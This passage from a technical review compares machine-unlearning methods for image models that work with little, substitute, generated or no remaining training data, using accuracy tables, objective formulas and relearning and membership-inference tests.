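With access to all the remaining data, DUCK lost almost no accuracy. Its accuracy on the forgotten images nearly matched its accuracy on test images, and both were close to those of full retraining. The extra data did not help OrthoGrad, whose test accuracy stayed about 9 points below full retraining and 8 points below its own accuracy on the forgotten images. A stopping rule based on the original model's test accuracy had ended unlearning while the network still treated the forgotten images differently from test images.

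OrthoGrad's result with all the data is in some doubt, because the same figures appear in a separate comparison of its components that Shamsian and colleagues describe as using the small-sample setup. Even so, in the small-sample result, SCAR kept 5.6 points more test accuracy at the same forget-set accuracy.

SCAR can fail on very small samples because it has to invert a covariance matrix. This was impossible with 1,000 ImageNet images, just as least squares fails when the accessible sample has fewer examples than parameters. Shamsian and colleagues report that OrthoGrad outperformed the other methods they compared on ImageNet at every sample size from 1,000 to 200,000. Their score combines the change in test accuracy with the distance from the forget-set target, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean higher test accuracy.

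### Substitute images

If none of the remaining data are accessible, an engineer can collect similar examples from elsewhere. Shamsian and colleagues tested this by replacing the accessible CIFAR-10 images with ImageNet images of the same ten kinds of object. The original network classified 49% of these substitutes correctly, compared with 82% of CIFAR-10 test images.

After random deletion, OrthoGrad's test accuracy was 68.4%, 5 points lower than with 5,000 genuine images. GDR-GMA reached 67.0%, DUCK 46.4% and NegGrad+ 19.9%. Further training on the substitute images alone, with no attempt to unlearn, gave 67.8%, so adapting to those images could account for most of OrthoGrad's drop. This training also lowered accuracy on the forget set to 78.6%, below the target of 82%.

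OrthoGrad again met the target, but its results were not close to those of retraining. It scored 81.0% on the forgotten images, 12.6 points higher than on test images. The gap was originally 14.1 points, so nearly all the apparent forgetting in this experiment was a general loss of accuracy.

### When small samples appear to be enough

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models*, obtained better results with substitutes. Their models fill in missing parts of a picture. An encoder turns the incomplete picture into a list of numbers, and a decoder turns those numbers into a complete picture. Unlearning changes only the encoder, by minimising

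$$\lVert E(x_r) - E_0(x_r)\rVert + \beta\,\lVert E(x_f) - E_0(\text{noise})\rVert$$

where $E_0$ and $E$ are the encoder before and after unlearning, $x_r$ and $x_f$ are incomplete pictures to keep and forget, and $\beta$ balances the two goals. The second term asks the encoder to treat a forgotten picture like random noise. Unlike the error in gradient ascent, it has a minimum, so the process has somewhere to stop.

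Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to measure how much the completed pictures differ from real ones; lower is better. The table gives the FID for classes the models should keep, after the models filled in a large central area of each picture.

| Model | Original | New method, real images | New method, substitutes | Raising the error, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 12.2 | 13.4 | 17.9 | 34.1 |
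| VQ-GAN | 14.4 | 15.0 | 17.6 | 16.9 |
| Masked autoencoder | 56.7 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 75.8 |

For VQ-GAN, the real accessible sample was 10,000 images, 100 from each of 100 classes, the same total as in Shamsian and colleagues' ImageNet test. Quality hardly changed, but Li and colleagues measured it on the same 100 classes. The substitute images came from other classes, so the results with substitutes show the damage to classes that the engineer had no images of. The diffusion model's FID rose by almost half, a larger loss than the "slight performance drop" that Li and colleagues describe. The substitutes also weakened forgetting, since the diffusion model's FID on the forgotten classes was 75.5 instead of 107.9.

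Training with their objective probably extracts more information from each image than ordinary training does, because the original encoder's output provides targets for many numbers at once, while a label only identifies the right class. The substitutes need no labels, just as Unlearning Least Squares can use unlabelled records.

A different approach searches for a good compromise between the original model and one that has already been through unlearning. Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, connect the two sets of parameters with a curve:

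$$w(t) = (1-t)^2 w_{\text{original}} + 2t(1-t)\,w_{\text{control}} + t^2 w_{\text{unlearned}}$$

The method trains only the curve's control point, using gradient-difference training at random positions on the curve, and then selects the position $t$ whose accuracies are closest to the targets. The penalty that drives forgetting changes during training and drops to zero once accuracy on a random forget set reaches the original model's validation accuracy, which prevents the runaway ascent seen in the other experiments.

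With all the remaining data, the curve method came close to retraining on CIFAR-10 after a random tenth of the training set was deleted. Retraining gave 89.6% accuracy on the test set and 89.5% on the forget set, and the curve method gave 89.1% and 89.7%. NegGrad+, the starting point for the curve, had similar test accuracy but still had 93.0% accuracy on the forget set.

Shi and Wang report that the adaptive penalty makes their method less sensitive to a shortage of remaining data. However, the method needs a separate validation set to set the target, and theirs for CIFAR-10 had 1,000 images. If a clinic had only 20 scans for validation, a measured accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 9 points, so the clinic might stop much too early or too late.

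### Why the results differ so much

Sample size explains only part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues removed whole classes, which can be much easier than removing random images because a whole class differs more from the remaining images and gives the method a clear target of zero accuracy. In Shamsian and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, SCRUB failed to make ResNet18 forget random images. With the same network and another 10,000 accessible images, it lowered accuracy on a deleted class to 0.5% and kept test accuracy at 69.4%. After SCRUB was applied to ViT, however, the model still recognised 46% of a deleted class and lost 5 points of test accuracy.

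Removing a whole class can still lower accuracy on similar classes, by an amount that varies between tasks. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, GDR-GMA lowered accuracy on related kinds of fish by 58 points. When the researchers tried to make a ViT forget dogs, accuracy on other mammals fell by only 10 points, but the network still classified 24% of the dogs correctly.

They also corrected a language classifier that had learned to label toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal. GDR-GMA reduced the share of those sentences that were mislabeled from 78% to 20%, but accuracy on harmless sentences about the same people fell from 95% to 84%. SalUn, which mainly changes the parameters most important to the forget set, reduced the mislabeled share to 12%, but accuracy on the harmless sentences fell to 58%. All these experiments used the full remaining data, so sample size cannot explain the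 different results.

An engineer with only a few accessible examples could use some that resemble the forget set for editing and hold out other similar ones to check for damage. Twenty held-out examples would give only a rough estimate of accuracy, but they could reveal a loss as large as the one on the related fish.

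## Unlearning with generated data or no remaining data

An engineer with no remaining data and no similar images from elsewhere can use the trained model itself to generate substitutes for the missing examples. Another option is to edit the model so narrowly that little needs to be done to preserve its other predictions. Both approaches can keep most of a model's accuracy when the request is to remove a whole class, but removing individual examples is harder.

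### Rebuilding the training data

The earlier class with scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 shows the difficulty. Suppose the model stores only the average, 4, and the engineer generates new scores scattered around it. If the owner of the 6 asks for its deletion, the correct average becomes 3.5. A model trained on the generated scores would still give an average of about 4, because the deleted 6 helped set the average they came from. Generating more scores would not help, because they contain no information about the class beyond the stored average.

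Removing a whole class is easier. The engineer can discard the generated examples of that class and keep the rest, which come from averages that the deleted class never affected. Classes separate less cleanly in a neural network because they share internal features. The clinic has little use for this approach, because it still has 45 real scans and any generated scans would come from a model trained on the 15 withdrawn ones.

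Yoon and colleagues generate substitutes by model inversion, which searches for inputs that a trained model recognises as members of a class. Their engineer has the model and a few forget examples, but none of the remaining data. The method has three steps:

1. A generator learns to turn random noise and a class label into an image. Its training rewards varied images that the original model confidently assigns to the right class, even after flipping or cropping. An extra label stands for images whose internal features resemble those of the forget examples.
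2. A filter discards images about which the model is unsure, then separates those that resemble the forget examples from the rest.
3. The model trains briefly on the forget-like images with random labels, and then on the other images, using the original model's predictions as labels.

Many networks have batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal values during training and keep running averages of their means and variances. These averages make inversion easier. In a test of correcting the mislabelled barred sevens, requiring generated images to match the averages raised accuracy on the other digits from 95.7% to 99.3%.

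Colour photographs were harder to replace. When Yoon and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 classifier forget trucks, its accuracy on trucks fell to 1.6%, but its accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 92.7% to 86.4%, compared with 92.9% after retraining. The 86.4% was the same whether the method had all of the truck images or only 3% of them, so the loss probably came from the substitute images for the other classes. The researchers suggest that those images lacked quality and variety.

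A model's confidence is a poor measure of how realistic a generated image is. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that a model was about as confident in inverted images as in real ones of the same class, although the inverted images were not visually recognisable. Such images can pass a confidence filter without containing the details that distinguish real objects.

Generated examples can also pass on the original model's mistakes. A model retrained without the mislabelled barred sevens read 74.5% of barred sevens correctly, but the standard version of the inversion method read only 7.0% correctly, even with the complete forget set. This may be because the original model supplied the labels, so any barred seven that the filter missed would still have been labelled as a 2. Supplying the correct labels for the forget set raised the inversion method's accuracy on barred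 sevens to 100%, but that adds information that was not in the original model.

*Representation Unlearning* (2026) describes a similar limit for a method that uses the classifier's own weights to represent the missing classes. Any mismatch between those weights and the real classes limits how much accuracy the method can keep. When the researchers added noise to the weights, accuracy on the remaining classes fell, but the model still forgot the target class.

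### Copying a model without one class

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, used neither the remaining examples nor the forget examples. Their simpler method generates images by adjusting noise until the model makes small errors on images for the remaining classes and large errors on images for the forgotten class. It then trains the model on these images. This reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on the remaining classes from 84% to 20%.

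Their better method, gated knowledge transfer (GKT), trains a new network, the student, to imitate the original model, the teacher. The student starts from random parameters. A generator produces images that maximise the disagreement between the two,

$$\sum_i t_i \ln\frac{t_i}{s_i}$$

where $t_i$ and $s_i$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to class $i$. The student then learns to reduce that disagreement. A filter discards any image to which the teacher gives the forgotten class a probability of 0.01 or more, so the student should learn only the other classes.

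GKT scored 82.0% on the remaining CIFAR-10 classes with the AllCNN network, compared with 85.7% for retraining. With ResNet9, it scored 56.8%, compared with 85.6% for retraining. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Fogarty and colleagues, 2024) tested GKT on CIFAR-100 with two other networks. Its accuracy on the remaining classes was 1.0% and 2.3%, compared with 1% for random guessing among 100 classes.

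Training for too long can restore the forgotten class. Once the student matches the teacher on the other classes, most of their remaining disagreement is about the forgotten class, so the generator focuses on it. The filter still passes some images with information about that class. For example, an image with a probability of 0.009 for the forgotten class passes, and the student learns that it resembles the class more than an image with a probability of 0.0001 does. In one run on handwritten digits, accuracy on the forgotten class rose sharply after about 250 rounds.

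For each student, Chundawat and colleagues reported the saved version with the best accuracy on the remaining classes and 0% accuracy on the forgotten class. Choosing that version requires real examples of both the remaining and forgotten classes, which the engineer is assumed not to have. The published accuracies therefore show what GKT can achieve if the engineer knows when to stop training.

### Generated images that erase a class

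Song and colleagues consider an engineer who has a small sample of the remaining data but no forget examples. Their method, GFOES, generates images that the original model would not assign to the forgotten class, then labels them as members of it. These images aren't meant to resemble the class, unlike GENIU's stand-ins, which imitate real examples. If the model must forget cats, training on the GFOES images teaches it to use the label "cat" for unrelated patterns.

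GFOES works as follows:

1. A generator produces images from random noise. The method measures the original model's error, $L_f$, when these images carry the forgotten class's label. It then runs a trial round of training on the generated images and the accessible sample, and measures the error on the sample, $L_r$. The generator learns to minimise

$$\frac{\lambda}{L_f} + (1-\lambda)L_r$$

where $\lambda$ adjusts automatically to give more weight to the larger of $1/L_f$ and $L_r$.

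2. In the erasure phase, the model trains for one pass on the generated images and the accessible sample with a large step size, 0.004.
3. In the recovery phase, the model trains for one pass on the accessible sample alone, with a step size of 0.0004.

The experiments used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 5%, 10% or 20% of each remaining class accessible. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the remaining classes after one class was removed.

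| Method | CIFAR-10, 250 images per class | CIFAR-10, 1,000 per class | CIFAR-100, 25 per class | CIFAR-100, 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.23 | 90.23 | 71.47 | 71.47 |
| Trained from scratch on the sample | 47.21 | 69.38 | 46.44 | 53.50 |
| GFOES | 86.35 | 88.97 | 66.34 | 69.95 |
| UNSIR | 84.00 | 86.94 | 64.21 | 67.22 |
| Model inversion | 77.23 | 81.47 | 62.35 | 67.49 |
| GKT | 55.23 | 55.23 | 46.17 | 46.17 |

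GFOES had the highest accuracy on the remaining classes of any unlearning method in every column, and it scored zero on the forgotten class. Song and colleagues trained their "Retrain" model on only the accessible sample. Retraining on all the remaining data would probably give about the same accuracy on the remaining classes as the original model. Compared with the original model, GFOES lost roughly 1 to 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2 to 5 on CIFAR-100.

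The models trained from scratch may also have been unusually weak. With 600 Fashion-MNIST images per class, Song and colleagues' model scored 57.9%, while the GENIU study's retrained model scored 81.6%. The studies used different training recipes, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the shortage of images was not the only reason for the lower score. The comparison with Yoon and colleagues' model inversion is not quite fair either, because Song and colleagues gave that method random noise in place of the forget examples it needs.

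Most of the accuracy came from the real images, while the generated ones mainly caused the forgetting. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 500 accessible images per class, further training on those images alone, with the small step size, kept 88.8% accuracy on the remaining classes but left 38.7% on the forgotten class. GFOES reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero and kept 87.5% on the remaining classes. When the erasure phase used only generated images, accuracy on the remaining classes fell to 60.8%, even though the recovery phase still used real ones.

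GFOES therefore needs some real examples of every remaining class. It is also built to remove whole classes, because the generated images target a label. If 15 patients with the same disease withdrew their scans and others did not, teaching the model a false meaning for the disease's label would harm its predictions for the patients who stayed.

### Reducing sensitivity to the forget examples

The other approach uses the forget examples themselves and tries to limit what the edit changes. Foster and colleagues proposed an early version called JiT (Just in Time unlearning). It adds small random changes $\xi$ to each forget example $x$ and reduces the average of

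$$\frac{\lVert f(x)-f(x+\xi)\rVert}{\lVert\xi\rVert}$$

where $f$ is the model's output. A large value means that the output changes quickly near the example, which often happens close to a decision boundary. Smoothing the output there moves the boundary towards the example and makes the prediction less certain. In a flat region, where many similar examples support the same prediction, the method changes little.

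Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Remaining-Data-Free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution*, make the target more specific. Their method, MU-Mis, measures how strongly each class's score responds to small changes in an image's pixels. Training raises this sensitivity for images in the training set, especially for the score of the correct class. In retrained models, the gap between the correct class's sensitivity and that of other classes was usually smaller on the deleted images. The researchers therefore treat the gap as an estimate of how much an image contributed to training, and reduce it by minimising

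$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\Big(\lVert\nabla_x f_c(x)\rVert^2-\lVert\nabla_x f_{c'}(x)\rVert^2\Big)$$

where $S$ is the forget set, $f_c$ is the score for the image's correct class and $f_{c'}$ is the score for another class, chosen at random each time. The gradient $\nabla_x$ lists how fast a score changes with each pixel.

A linear classifier shows why this works more naturally for a whole class than for scattered examples. Its score for class $c$ is $w_c^\top x$, so its sensitivity is the length of $w_c$, whatever the image. If the forget set is one class, minimising the formula shrinks that class's weights and enlarges the others. If the forget set contains equally many examples of every class, the terms cancel on average and nothing changes. In a neural network, sensitivity differs from image to image, which makes more selective removal possible. The researchers also attribute the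 limited damage to the gradients of these sensitivities being nearly perpendicular for different images. OrthoGrad needs access to real examples to find directions that do little harm.

The formula has no lower limit, because the sensitivity of the other classes can keep growing, so MU-Mis needs a stopping rule. During the edit, that sensitivity first falls and then recovers, and accuracy on the remaining data follows a similar path. MU-Mis stops once the sensitivity has risen from its lowest point to a set fraction of its starting value, which the engineer can check using only the forget examples. The researchers found this pattern in experiments where they could also measure accuracy on the remaining data, so it is not guaranteed to hold for every model.

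The next table gives test accuracy in percent. SalUn uses the remaining data, while the methods below it do not. SCAR uses unrelated images instead. All columns except the last are for ResNet18.

| Method | CIFAR-100, one class | CIFAR-100 in 20 groups, rockets | Tiny ImageNet, one class | Tiny ImageNet, one class, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.47 | 85.21 | 65.50 | 84.23 |
| Retrained | 75.76 | 84.07 | 64.90 | 85.92 |
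| SalUn | 75.85 | 84.00 | 64.88 | 83.49 |
| MU-Mis | 75.64 | 83.50 | 64.85 | 82.17 |
| SCAR | 70.66 | 76.26 | 59.62 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 69.23 | 62.48 | 59.26 | 62.88 |
| JiT | 64.87 | 58.60 | 53.16 | – |

With ResNet18, MU-Mis's accuracy was within 0.6 points of retraining in all three tests. Eight methods that used the remaining data scored between 73.4% and 76.0% on CIFAR-100, so MU-Mis lost very little accuracy here by working without it. Some of the drop from the original model is unavoidable because the test set still includes the forgotten class. With the larger ViT network, MU-Mis took 3 minutes and SalUn took 81, but MU-Mis's accuracy was almost 4 points below retraining.

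JiT did much better in tests by its developers, Foster and colleagues. It made a VGG11 network forget most rocket images in CIFAR-100 while keeping 66.2% accuracy on the other classes, compared with 66.3% for the original model. Foster and colleagues tuned JiT with a search of 250 runs for each kind of request, and warn that batch normalisation can interfere with it. ResNet18 uses batch normalisation, which may explain part of the difference.

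MU-Mis can remove part of a class, but it needs the examples to be forgotten, which the owner may already have had to erase. For random sets of images, Cheng, Huang and colleagues report that MU-Mis beat the other methods that use no remaining data but fell short of the strongest competitor, RUM. They offer no certificate of unlearning, and the earlier limits on unlearning without remaining data still apply.

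*Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* combines the two approaches. It uses adversarial examples (inputs altered to change a model's prediction) as substitutes for the remaining data, then restricts the edit to a chosen subspace to avoid removing too much.

### Can the model relearn the class?

A classifier can have zero accuracy on a class and still retain most of what it learned about that class. Its earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and its last layer uses those features to choose a label. If unlearning mainly changes the last layer, the features of images from the forgotten class may still form a distinct cluster, even though the model no longer assigns them that label.

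*Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) tests whether a model can relearn a forgotten class, using real images only for the final measurement. The test gives the model's last layer random vectors to classify in place of image features. For each remaining class, it keeps the vectors that the layer assigns to that class most confidently. It relabels the least confidently classified vectors, which tend to lie near decision boundaries, as the forgotten class. It then retrains only the last layer on both sets.

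Random vectors can help because a training step on the relabelled ones adds a multiple of their average, $\mu_S$, to the forgotten class's weights. Let $\mu_E$ be the average features of real images from that class. Dehghani and colleagues prove that the step raises the class's expected lead over another class if

$$\mu_S^\top \mu_E > |r|$$

where $r$ is an approximation error. The random vectors therefore need not look like the forgotten class, as long as their average points in roughly the same direction.

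Comparison with a retrained model is essential, because features learned from other classes may be enough to identify a class that was absent from its training data. The table shows accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, averaged over tests in which each of the ten classes was forgotten in turn.

| Method | Remaining classes after unlearning | Forgotten class after unlearning | Forgotten class after relearning |
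|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 95.19 | 0.00 | 32.72 |
| SCRUB | 94.30 | 0.00 | 33.18 |
| NegGrad+ | 88.56 | 0.01 | 23.07 |
| SalUn | 94.21 | 8.41 | 80.92 |
| Bad Teacher | 92.36 | 1.13 | 96.24 |
| DELETE | 94.97 | 0.00 | 95.19 |

After unlearning, DELETE and SCRUB both keep about 95% accuracy on the remaining classes and score zero on the forgotten one. But the relearning test restored DELETE's accuracy on the forgotten class to 95%, while SCRUB's rose only to 33%, about the same as a retrained model's. High accuracy on the remaining classes therefore doesn't show whether forgetting is real or superficial. Relearning also lowered DELETE's accuracy on the remaining classes by about 4 points.

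The results depend on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, relearning from random vectors restored accuracy on the forgotten class to 75% for SCRUB, 47% for the retrained model and 36% for SalUn. On Tiny ImageNet, SalUn reached 23% and the retrained model 39%. An older test that uses five real images of the forgotten class gave the opposite result, with SalUn reaching 58% and the retrained model only 4%. Failure to relearn a class from random vectors is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone. Successful relearning also doesn't show that anyone could reconstruct the deleted images.

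Dehghani and colleagues tested ten methods, but not GKT, GFOES or MU-Mis. Chundawat and colleagues compared how many training steps GKT models and retrained models needed to relearn the forgotten class from real images. With AllCNN, the GKT model needed 81% as many steps as the retrained one on CIFAR-10, but only 37% as many on SVHN, the house-number dataset. The SVHN model had kept 92.4% accuracy on the remaining classes, so it probably also retained some information about the class it was supposed to forget.

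Song and colleagues plotted the network's features and found that images of the forgotten class still formed a cluster after UNSIR but not after GFOES. They also found that GFOES changed the earlier layers more than UNSIR did. This suggests that GFOES alters more than the last layer, but a plot can hide structure that a classifier could still use.

MU-Mis closely matched retraining on accuracy but not on a membership inference attack. When asked to forget pictures of the sea within a broader group, the MU-Mis model classified 81.0% of them correctly and the retrained model 80.9%. The attack classified 52% of the deleted pictures as training data for the retrained model, but only 1% for the MU-Mis model. The MU-Mis model evidently responds to those pictures quite differently from a model that never saw them, and someone who noticed the difference might tell which pictures its owner had deleted.
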